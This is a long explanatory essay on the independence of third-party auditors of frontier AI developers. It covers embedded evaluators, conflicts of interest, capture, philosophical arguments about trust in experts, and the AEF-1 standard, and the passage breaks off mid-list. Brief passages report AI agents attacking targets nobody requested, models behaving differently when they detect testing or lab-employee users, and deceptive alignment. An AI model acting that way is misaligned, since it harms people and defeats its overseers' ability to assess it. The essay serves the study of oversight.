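# The independence of third-party AI auditors, and how it can be lost

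## Who audits frontier AI developers, and what does independence mean?

A third-party AI auditor is an organisation outside an AI company that checks the company's models, its safety practices, or its claims about either. Many auditors call themselves evaluators. Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of the day, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. An auditor might test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether the company's monitoring would notice an AI agent working against its instructions. Legislators, customers and journalists then rely on the auditor's report because they cannot repeat the work themselves.

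Relying on a favorable audit makes sense only if the auditor would have reported bad news just as readily. An auditor is independent, roughly, if it can choose its methods, reach its own conclusions and publish them without the developer's influence. Hardly any AI auditor fully fits that description, since most of what an auditor needs to see belongs to the developer.

### Kinds of audit

Audits in any industry differ by who does the checking. In a first-party audit, a company checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or business partner checks the company, as when a bank inspects a software supplier before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, the checking is done by a body that is neither the company nor someone who relies on the result to do business with it.

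First-party work is useful because employees see more than anyone else. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that its value for accountability depends on how much power and independence the internal unit has, and that "evaluation" is a fairer word than "audit" when a product team checks its own product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company's statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but lack the access to judge the risk. Auditing AI is difficult mostly because it requires both independence and access, and only the company under audit can grant the access.

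Audits also differ in what they examine. Someone testing a model gives it tasks and studies what it does. Someone auditing a company looks at records, security arrangements and decisions, and talks to staff. Brundage and colleagues offer a vocabulary for this:

- *Evaluation* is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it.
- *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim is true, for instance a stated figure for the computing power used in training.
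- *Assessment* covers either or both.
- An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can have assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

To check a developer's claim that it monitors every AI agent working on its internal systems, an auditor would have to look at the logs and ask the people who run the monitor, because questioning the model can't settle it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to routinely examine the whole company in this way, since a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the auditors introduced below, co-wrote the paper, so its call for more auditing comes partly from people who would do it. The paper's definitions don't depend on that.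 In everyday use, though, "audit" can mean anything from a week of model tests to a months-long inspection, so it is worth checking which one a given report describes.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can open an account and question a released model. Developers keep the rest private, including the training data, the internal test results, the incident reports, the minutes of the group that decided the model was safe enough, and usually the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons, which are that some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues accept much of this secrecy as legitimate and expect private information to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep their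 most dangerous systems for internal use. They add that much of the material would mean little to a lay reader.

Testing the public product is an imperfect substitute. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, so they give little reason to abandon public testing, but a result obtained by one kind of user may not quite hold for another.

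A published audit does not always include the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and tell readers which of them rested on missing material, but readers have to trust METR about the evidence they cannot see.

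### The auditors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests, according to TIME. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour and builds tools for overseeing it. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, works on biological risks, including whether models could help someone cause a pandemic.

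Apollo Research (2024) described itself as an evaluation organisation focused on "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning systems that appear to share their developers' goals while pursuing others. Goodfire is a venture-funded company that develops methods for reading the inner workings of neural networks. Accenture is a publicly traded consulting firm whose specialist arm in this field is the British AI company Faculty.

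Two of the auditors are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the British government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

The auditors also have an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose standard AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The similarly named Frontier Model Forum is the developers' association.

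### From pre-release tests to embedded evaluators

OpenAI has used outside testers since the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists independent evaluations in areas such as cybersecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe a model directly. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counted 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the developer had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Developers may fix problems without announcing it, and outsiders can't distinguish those cases from problems left unfixed, so the count is a better measure of accountability than of how many problems remain.

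Until recently, outside testers typically examined the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this falls short. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the procedures around the model as on the model itself. And models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, but the point about internal use is hard to dispute. METR had already tried something broader than a pre-release test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Why donate?* describes as a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside developers.

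In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the incident in an essay calling for slower progress, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Outsiders who work in this way are called embedded evaluators. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. Embedded evaluators are somewhat less independent than those supervisors, because an AI developer, unlike a bank, can end the arrangement.

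Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day. By the end of the month, six companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This was less than Altman had promised, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In early December, the White House said that AI companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

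### Four parts of independence

"Independent" appears in nearly all of these announcements, and it covers at least four separate matters.

An auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses it. A developer that chooses its own auditor can pass over those with a reputation for harshness, and auditors know this. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. In the embedding arrangements of autumn 2026, the developers issued the invitations.

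Auditors also differ in who pays them. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. METR relies mostly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies.

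For now, the developer decides which models the auditor can test, which documents it can read, which employees it can question, and when. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to judge which signals are meaningful.

Finally, developers commonly hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from the auditor's published report. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not use this power merely because a finding was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

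An auditor can be independent in one of these respects and much less so in another. METR's finances are about as separate from the developers as one could reasonably expect, yet Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public would see. A government institute is funded by taxpayers but still needs a developer's cooperation to test a model that only the developer has. When people disagree about whether an auditor is independent overall, both sides are often right about different aspects of its independence.

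Accountants have long distinguished between independence in fact and independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if no outside pressure affects its judgement. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable, well-informed outsider would see no reason to suspect otherwise. A conflict of interest, meaning a tie of money, career or loyalty that could sway an auditor, damages independence in appearance even when it does not affect the auditor's judgement.

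METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the disclosure and argues that under the rules for financial auditors METR would probably have to recuse itself. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophe from AI. Such ties could make an auditor too alarmed as easily as too lenient. Neither complaint includes an example of a distorted finding. But readers who cannot inspect the evidence must judge auditors largely by appearances, so auditors cannot dismiss these complaints.

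### Capture

The strongest word for lost independence is capture, which comes from the study of government regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry often seeks and obtains regulation that is run for its own benefit, for example to keep competitors out. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss defined capture more strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Under their definition, regulation must repeatedly shift from the public's interest to the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and worked for it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulator still does some good but less than it should.

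Most AI auditors are not regulators. They cannot fine a developer or block a release, and the benefit they can offer a developer is their good opinion. The requirement of intent also fits them badly. A chapter by James Kwak in Carpenter and Moss's book describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see matters as the industry does because they share its background, admire its people or spend their days with them. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it. Edwards called embedding evaluators "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", though this was a prediction and she had no case to report. For auditors, then, capture is a lasting shift, by one auditor or the whole auditing community, toward serving the audited companies' interests over the public's, whether or not anyone intended it.

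Bribery differs from capture in that both parties knowingly trade a payment for a particular finding. A captured auditor may never receive anything improper and may sincerely believe everything it publishes, so rules against corrupt payments do little about capture.

Incompetence is harder to distinguish from capture, because in AI testing both tend to produce errors in the company's favour. An incompetent auditor would in principle err in both directions, but a clumsy test for a dangerous ability will usually miss it, which is the result the company was hoping for. A run of clean reports could therefore mean a safe model, a weak auditor or a captured one. Telling them apart requires looking at how the auditor works: whether it tried hard to make the model misbehave, how much evidence it asked for before giving reassurance, and whether it now asks for less than it used to.

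## Why does trusting one auditor mean trusting the standards of the whole community?

Few people who rely on an AI audit can see how the auditor worked. Philosophers have long argued about this kind of reliance on specialists, and Torsten Wilholt, one of them, concluded that anyone who trusts a single scientific result also trusts the research community it came from. He was writing about fields such as toxicology and medicine, but little in his argument is specific to them, so it should also hold for AI auditors, provided that they form the right kind of community.

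### Believing what others have checked

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He thinks such beliefs can be rational. A layperson may believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Her reasons are about the expert, so learning that oncologists have studied smoking doesn't strengthen the medical case against it. A chain of such reasons has to end with someone who has the evidence. For METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, it ends with the METR staff who saw the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published report.

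A layperson with enough time and talent could perhaps check experts' claims on any one subject herself. But Hardwig argues that if she tried this on every subject, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable than if she deferred to experts. She can also ask a second expert about the first, as a patient asks the family doctor about cardiologists, but she then depends on the second expert's judgement as well. The same is true of a journalist who asks one AI evaluator whether another's report is sound. If both evaluators learned the same habits in the same few organisations, the second opinion is weaker evidence than it seems.

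Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that Hardwig had made this kind of trust sound blind. Laypeople often have evidence about the expert, and it can make a great difference. In one of his examples, a driver in a parked car has his eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Goldman's main concern is the "novice/2-expert problem", in which two experts disagree and the listener knows too little about the subject to judge between them directly. A juror faces a similar problem when two eyewitnesses contradict each other. She did not see the crime, but she can ask whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

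The equivalent checks are harder with experts. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, summarise the evidence that Goldman and like-minded philosophers think a listener normally has: several people confirming the same report, signs that the expert is sincere and competent, and the expert's record of true predictions. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether comparing rival experts leaves a layperson with a better-justified view. Miller, defending Hardwig, raises a difficulty that matters a good deal for audits. Scientists sometimes announce a discovery on defective evidence, and a colleague who hears the announcement may have exactly the same reasons to trust it as she would if the evidence were sound, because she has never seen the evidence herself.

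### Two honest auditors with the same finding

This can happen with honest, competent auditors. Suppose auditors A and B each test 1,000 frontier models, of which 200 have a dangerous capability and 800 are safe. Auditor A's tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of the safe ones. Auditor B's tests catch 60% and wrongly flag 2%.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 180 | 120 |
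| Dangerous models cleared by mistake | 20 | 80 |
| Safe models flagged by mistake | 160 | 16 |
| Safe models cleared | 640 | 784 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 20 / (20 + 640) = 3.0% | 80 / (80 + 784) = 9.3% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 180 / (180 + 160) = 53% | 120 / (120 + 16) = 88% |
| Correct verdicts | 82% | 90% |

Both auditors write "no dangerous capability found" about every model they clear. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is about 3% if A wrote the report and about 9% if B did. A reader who doesn't know which kind of auditor wrote it can only use the pooled rate, which is 100 dangerous models among 1,524 cleared ones, or 6.6%. She will trust A's reports too little and B's too much. Both auditors are sincere and skilled, so checking for those qualities won't help her tell them apart.

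B gives the right verdict more often than A, and nearly half of A's flags are false alarms. But replacing B with A would catch 60 more dangerous models and wrongly flag 144 more safe ones. The switch is worth making if missing a dangerous model is more than 2.4 times as bad as wrongly flagging a safe one. Someone worried about engineered pandemics would put the ratio far higher. A developer with a product ready to ship might sincerely put it lower, at least for milder dangers. So the two could disagree about which auditor to hire even if they agreed on every number in the table.

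### From errors to conventions

Wilholt set out his argument in *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013) and developed it in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* (2015). It begins with a trade-off between two kinds of error. An investigation can report something that isn't there (a false positive) or miss something that is (a false negative). Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of such errors when someone accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. An AI auditor looking for dangerous capabilities could flag a safe model, which is a false positive, or clear a dangerous one, which is a false negative.

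Choosing the method that is right most often does not avoid the trade-off, as Wilholt shows with a rapid HIV test. Germany has about 80 million people, and an estimated 40,000 carry the virus. If everyone were tested, a test that catches every carrier and gives the correct result to 99.7% of everyone else would produce 239,880 false positives, so 99.70% of its results would be right. A fake test that always reads "negative" would be wrong only about the 40,000 carriers, so 99.95% of its results would be right. The fake test is more accurate overall, but it is useless. Similarly, an auditor who cleared every model without examining it would have an excellent record if dangerous models were rare.

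The two kinds of error therefore need separate accounts. Wilholt adds a third quantity, power, by which he means how often a method gives a definite answer for a given amount of effort. (Statisticians use the word differently.) Scientists could make their published findings more reliable by demanding stronger statistical evidence, but they would then have far fewer findings. An auditor could likewise beat both A and B on errors by writing "inconclusive" whenever the results were unclear, and would be little help to anyone who had to decide about a release the following week. Wilholt combines the three quantities in what he calls a distribution of inductive risks:

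DIR = ⟨reliability of positive results, reliability of negative results, power⟩

In the invented example, auditor A's first two values are 53% and 97%, and auditor B's are 88% and 91%. If both always reach a verdict with the same effort, they have equal power, the third value. It is easy to raise one value by lowering another. How to weigh them depends on how bad each kind of error would be and how much a correct answer is worth. The aim of finding the truth can't settle the weighting, because all three values are part of that aim. Wilholt (2009), in *Die Objektivität der Wissenschaften als soziales Phänomen*, argues that no universal principle supplies a neutral standard for these value judgements.

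If scientists each struck their own balance between false alarms and missed discoveries, their colleagues would have to work out, for every paper, which balance its author had chosen. Wilholt thinks this would be so cumbersome that scientists could no longer build on each other's results. Research communities instead limit the choice through shared conventions. Many fields treat a result as statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as striking no more than 5% of the time. Medical researchers register a clinical trial before it starts, so that disappointing results are harder to hide. The 5% figure is partly arbitrary, like the side of the road people drive on, and much of its usefulness comes from everyone keeping to it. It also reflects a rough consensus about how bad each kind of error is.

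That consensus can be hard to see in the rule itself. Wilholt cites a proposal that every safety study of genetically modified plants should start from a hypothesis about how the plant could cause harm. This sounds like ordinary good practice, and it would lead researchers to mistake fewer chance correlations for harm. It would also make them more likely to miss a harm that nobody had thought of. People who adopted the rule would be accepting this trade-off, whether or not they had noticed it.

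Wilholt concludes that trust in a result is always partly trust that the community has set its limits suitably. Suppose the auditors in the example had a convention that every test must catch at least 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag at most 20% of safe ones. A clearance from any auditor who followed it would be wrong at most about 3% of the time, and a reader wouldn't need to know which auditor had issued it. She would still need some trust in the individual auditor, because conventions leave room for judgement. Wilholt thinks that in the best case this includes trusting the auditor to have the right attitude towards the consequences of being wrong.

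One step of this argument is weaker for the public than for scientists, because a toxicologist knows the conventions of toxicology and a member of the public usually does not. Shared standards help the public mainly through people who know them, such as regulators and specialist journalists, who can learn one set of rules far more easily than every auditor's private preferences. The public still depends on Hardwig's chain of experts, but a community's standards make that chain shorter.

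### Bias as a broken convention

If every balance between false alarms and missed harms reflects someone's values, it is hard to say what is wrong with research that favours its sponsor. The sponsor may care more about avoiding false alarms than its critics do. Wilholt (2009) tries to answer this in *Bias and values in scientific research*. One of his cases is bisphenol A, an ingredient of polycarbonate plastic that is toxic because it resembles the hormone oestrogen. As Ohnesorge (2020) recounts in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, many government-funded studies found that it caused cancer. Industry-funded researchers kept testing it on a strain of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen and finding no harm.

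Those researchers could defend their choice of rat as a value judgement, since bisphenol A has important uses and a false alarm would be expensive. Wilholt replies that they broke a rule of their own field. He considers research biased when someone departs from a written or unwritten convention of the research community to make a preferred result more likely. Toxicologists expect an experiment to include a positive control, a group of animals that receives a substance known to have the effect being tested. If those animals don't show the effect, the experiment could not have detected it in the others. In 2001 the US National Toxicology Program recommended choosing animals that respond to such controls, rather than ones that are merely familiar or convenient.

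*Flawed Experimental Design* (2010) criticises a later bisphenol A study for ignoring this recommendation, and adds that the recommendation was prompted by an earlier study that used an insensitive strain of rat and no positive control. At least one of the offences thus came before the written rule, so Wilholt must rely on an unwritten rule to condemn it. His definition allows this, but bias is harder to prove when the accused can deny that the rule existed. Auditors in a young field with few written rules could make the same denial.

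An AI auditor would be doing the equivalent of using the insensitive rat if it looked for a dangerous ability with a test that had never detected that ability in any model. Even if the auditor ran the test carefully and reported the result truthfully, the result would mean very little.

Wilholt's other case shows that bias can look like caution. Exposure to vinyl chloride, another chemical used in making plastics, had been linked to liver and brain cancer. The British epidemiologist Richard Doll, in work funded by the Chemical Manufacturers' Association, argued that brain cancers should not count towards the chemical's death toll because nobody had yet tested that link independently. Toxicologists later regarded accepting his conclusion as a failure of method. Asking for more evidence usually seems rigorous, but it makes a false negative more likely. An auditor who won't call a model dangerous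 without overwhelming proof is moving towards auditor B's balance.

### When the convention itself is bad

Wilholt's definition counts people as biased when they break conventions, but not when they follow a bad one. He acknowledged this limit in 2009, when he allowed that interests might distort the conventions themselves. Ohnesorge criticizes the definition for this limit, using drug testing as an example. Drug companies leave unpublished an estimated 95% of results from the first of the three phases of testing, so later researchers lose much of the evidence about which kinds of molecule do harm. The companies are breaking no convention, so they are not biased by Wilholt's definition. Ohnesorge proposes the name "structural industry bias" for cases in which industry influence creates or preserves a convention that works badly.

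He also argues that not every change of method is a trade-off. If companies published all their first-phase results, researchers would detect more harms and would be no worse at detecting benefits. Publication has other drawbacks, but this seems right, and it gives critics a way to attack a convention without first settling whose values should prevail. Ohnesorge draws a comparison with early thermometers. Physicists had to agree on mercury, air or alcohol before they could tell which was best, and the agreement was useful in itself. Later they tested the substances against one another. He thinks scientists should treat all conventions as provisional until someone can compare how well they work.

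The rest of the bisphenol A story supports him. Regulators in the United States and Europe gave great weight to industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of official rules on matters such as animal care, calibration and inspections. They rejected hundreds of academic and government studies, mainly for not following those rules. *Why public health agencies cannot depend on good laboratory practices* (2009) objects that the rules require neither independent replication nor the most sensitive tests available. A laboratory could follow them all and still run an experiment that was unlikely to find anything. The European Food Safety Authority, one of the regulators that had relied on such studies, later recommended cutting its estimate of a tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000.

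Miller thinks a convention can only be so bad, because a well-functioning research community could not work with rules that allowed far too many errors or almost none. This is plausible in a laboratory science, where other researchers build on a false result and sooner or later find that it doesn't hold up. Auditors get much less of this correction. A model cleared by mistake may never do visible harm, or may do harm that only the developer can see. A poor convention could therefore last longer among auditors than among chemists, and could get worse without anyone acting dishonestly.

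### Who should set the balance?

Boulicault and Schroeder (2021), in *Public Trust in Science*, read Wilholt as holding that a convention must fall within an acceptable range, but that its details matter little within that range. They point out that he says little about where the range ends, and they examine two proposals for setting the standard. Under both proposals, individual scientists don't choose the standard themselves.

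The first, from the philosopher Stephen John, is that scientists should publicly assert only what very strong evidence supports. Nearly anyone can then accept what they say, because it meets a stricter standard than most people would require. The drawback is that scientists would have to keep quiet about things that are merely likely. As Boulicault and Schroeder note, a 70% chance that a substance is a serious carcinogen is plenty of reason to avoid it. Auditors face a further problem, because "this model is dangerous" and "this model is safe" are both assertions. If both need near-certainty, many audits will be inconclusive. If only the claim of danger does, the auditor will resemble B, and people may take its silence as reassurance.

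Schroeder proposes that the standard should reflect democratic values, meaning the public's attitudes to risk as established by a fair procedure such as a deliberative poll. A citizen who would have set the standard differently can still accept the result as a basis for public decisions, much as she accepts an election that her side lost. Such a procedure is expensive, and it requires deciding whose values count. The relevant public is unusually hard to identify for a frontier AI model, which may have users in nearly every country.

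Boulicault and Schroeder combine the two approaches. They would apply John's high standards to research of little practical importance, such as discovering another moon of Jupiter, and democratic values to research on matters such as lethal toxins. For cases in between, they mainly want all scientists to draw the line in the same place. Tests for catastrophic abilities in AI models clearly belong with research on toxins, so on this view auditors shouldn't decide entirely among themselves how many dangerous models a test may miss.

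These proposals amend Wilholt's account more than they refute it. A reader who accepted either one would still rely on a rule that binds all auditors, but would mainly want the rule to be stricter or want a say in writing it.

A more radical suggestion is to stop giving verdicts. Gregor Betz, whose view Ohnesorge discusses, argues that scientists can avoid value judgements by stating how uncertain they are and letting others decide what to do. An auditor could publish its rates of missed dangers and false alarms, and readers could do the calculations in the table themselves. Auditors should do this where they can, because it would remove much of the confusion between A and B. Some would remain because nobody has a list of which frontier models are dangerous, so an auditor has to estimate its error rates on test cases it has chosen, and poorly chosen cases would make the estimates unreliable.

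Climate science has the same difficulty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has formal rules for expressing uncertainty, but its fourth report made no prediction about the melting of the West Antarctic ice because it excluded a study that had not yet passed peer review. Stephen John describes this as a judgement about inductive risk, and a reader could not have inferred it from a stated confidence level.

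### Could a good record or the right incentives be enough?

Some readers will object that they can trust an auditor without knowing anything about the standards of its field, if it has usually been right or would suffer for being wrong.

A good record is useful, but it takes a long time to become informative. Even if every dangerous model that A or B clears later does obvious harm, after ten clearances B still has a 38% chance of a spotless record, and A has a 26% chance of at least one public failure. Readers who went by the record could easily prefer the wrong auditor. Wilholt adds that many research teams exist only for a single study and have no record. Auditing organisations last longer, but a record earned with last year's tests may be a poor guide to how the same auditor will do on new models with new tests.

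The case for incentives is better. Rolin (2024), in *Earning epistemic trustworthiness*, describes the view that a listener needs no evidence of an expert's good character as long as institutions reward experts for speaking truthfully and punish them for deceiving. This would explain why people can reasonably rely on strangers. Rolin thinks incentives help but aren't enough. She cites Hardwig's later argument that dishonesty in science is hard to detect and punished too lightly to deter people. "There are no 'people-proof' institutions," he wrote. She also cites Karen Frost-Arnold's point that heavy monitoring can backfire, since some people who feel distrusted stop trying to deserve trust.

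Another problem for this view is that neither auditor A nor auditor B is dishonest. To reward one and penalise the other, an institution would first have to say how many dangerous models an auditor is allowed to miss. A court deciding whether an auditor had been negligent would similarly want to know what a competent auditor would have done. These incentives depend on a shared standard, so they can't replace one.

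### Are AI auditors a community yet?

For Wilholt, researchers form a community when they share methodological standards, not just a job title or a professional association. AI auditors already have the AI Evaluator Forum and its standard, AEF-1. For Wilholt's argument to apply in full, their standards would also have to limit the errors an auditor may risk. They might specify how hard an auditor must try to draw out a dangerous ability before reporting that it found none, or how it should show that its test could have found one.

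Such rules can be unwritten. Wilholt observes that researchers pick up many standards as habits during their training, and that some are built into widely used statistical software. A small field whose members borrow each other's tests and hire each other's staff could acquire conventions in the same way, without discussing them. Outsiders would then depend on rules they could not read or criticise.

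The variety among AI auditors is a reason not to treat them as one community. A biologist who tests whether a model could help someone cause a pandemic needs different standards of evidence from an engineer who tests whether an AI agent can evade monitoring, and she may take her standards from biology. Miller and Freiman also report a disagreement about how closely the members of a group must depend on each other before it makes sense to trust them collectively. Alexander Bird thinks the scientific community as a whole qualifies, because scientists rely so heavily on each other's theories, instruments and software, while K. Brad Wray thinks that only smaller research teams do. AI auditors seem closer to Wray's picture for now, since one auditor can usually reach its verdict without relying on another's.

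AI auditors are probably still a community in the making, so the reader of an AI audit is in a weaker position than the reader of a toxicology paper. She depends just as much on how the auditor balanced false positives against false negatives, but she has fewer settled rules for working out what that balance was.

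## What standards do AI auditors share so far?

The rules that AI auditors share mostly cover who may own an auditor, what it must disclose, and what the developer must let it see. They have far fewer shared rules about method, such as how thoroughly to test a model before concluding that it lacks a dangerous ability.

Rules about position were probably easier to write than rules about method, because other professions have had them for decades, while rules about method have to wait for the science of testing AI to develop. Rules about position are worth having, since an evaluator secretly owned by the developer would deserve little trust, however good its tests. But the hypothetical auditors A and B could both follow every rule about ownership, access and disclosure, and a clean report from B would still be weaker evidence that a model is safe, because B missed four times as many dangerous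 models.

### Before there were standards

The lack of common rules is an old complaint. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms, surveyed 152 people from this group and interviewed ten industry leaders. They concluded that "AI audit" was so poorly defined that outsiders could hardly check a company's claim to have been audited. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, and suggested that auditors might eventually be accredited.

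In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR corrected the impression that its early work had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR did the work under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release a model. METR called these projects informal pilots or research collaborations.

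### AEF-1 and the open letter

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 19-page standard, is the closest thing auditors now have to a common rulebook. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes it as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, and mentions that METR staff contributed to it. Transluce organised the Forum's launch in San Diego, and its invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, advertised the release of "a new standard for independent evaluations". Some of the evaluators who follow AEF-1 therefore also helped create it.

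Under section 2.2 of AEF-1, the developer, which the standard calls the "system provider", must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Under section 2.4, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The evaluator does this partly through a checklist, including whether the developer's competitors hold shares in the evaluator and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

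AEF-1 rules out control by the developer, but an evaluator can have many lesser ties and still comply if it discloses them. Readers then have to decide how much each tie matters.

The AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter of 18 September 2026, signed by more than 100 people, including the heads of several evaluation organisations. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, or do other significant business with it. The evaluator should never accept payment that depends on its findings, and should keep full editorial control. It should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company should give it the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff, and should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions.

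The letter does not bind developers, and some arrangements of autumn 2026 do not meet its standards. Transluce's access to OpenAI, for instance, is not comparable to an employee's. The letter also lets a company temporarily redact material to protect security, privacy, public safety, customers' information or "critical interests in intellectual property". Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of its research. According to METR, Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That reason sounds close to the letter's exception for intellectual property, so a developer could probably follow the letter and still withhold the evidence that readers most need.

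The Forum lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In the summary, METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Transluce applied the standard in an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health.

SecureBio has added its own principles for assessing models. Under these, developers have no authority to redact results to hide a poor performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone do harm, after checking it against a list or consulting outside experts, and says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test tasks private, because a model's results on them could reveal that the developer had trained it on the published ones. The rule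 about private tasks concerns method, and it came from one evaluator with a particular subject.

### The gaps in AEF-1

In late November 2026, Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members have too many financial and personal ties to the AI industry to call themselves independent. People involved in the Forum's project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it but was not reassured, and on 3 December he published a reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which is the most detailed criticism of the standard so far.

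Bak-Coleman begins with an invented case and claims that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of its conflicts of interest. The co-founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, who stays at the company. He leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. Their father has been asked to invest in the company. While the co-founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus new shares. He fears that he would lose the job and any later evaluations if his report were critical, so he writes a favourable one.

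The general duty in section 2.4 still requires evaluators to disclose these ties, even though the checklist doesn't specifically ask about them. The gaps in the checklist matter because an evaluator relying on the general duty must decide which ties are relevant, and someone hoping for a job is badly placed to decide that. A specific question also makes an omission easier to prove.

The clearest gap concerns time. AEF-1's employment question covers people who work for the developer during the evaluation, so it misses anyone who left last month or expects to start next month. Bak-Coleman compares this with the rules of *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, under which authors must disclose competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. He gives three cases:

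- One of the evaluators who assessed Anthropic for METR was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate.
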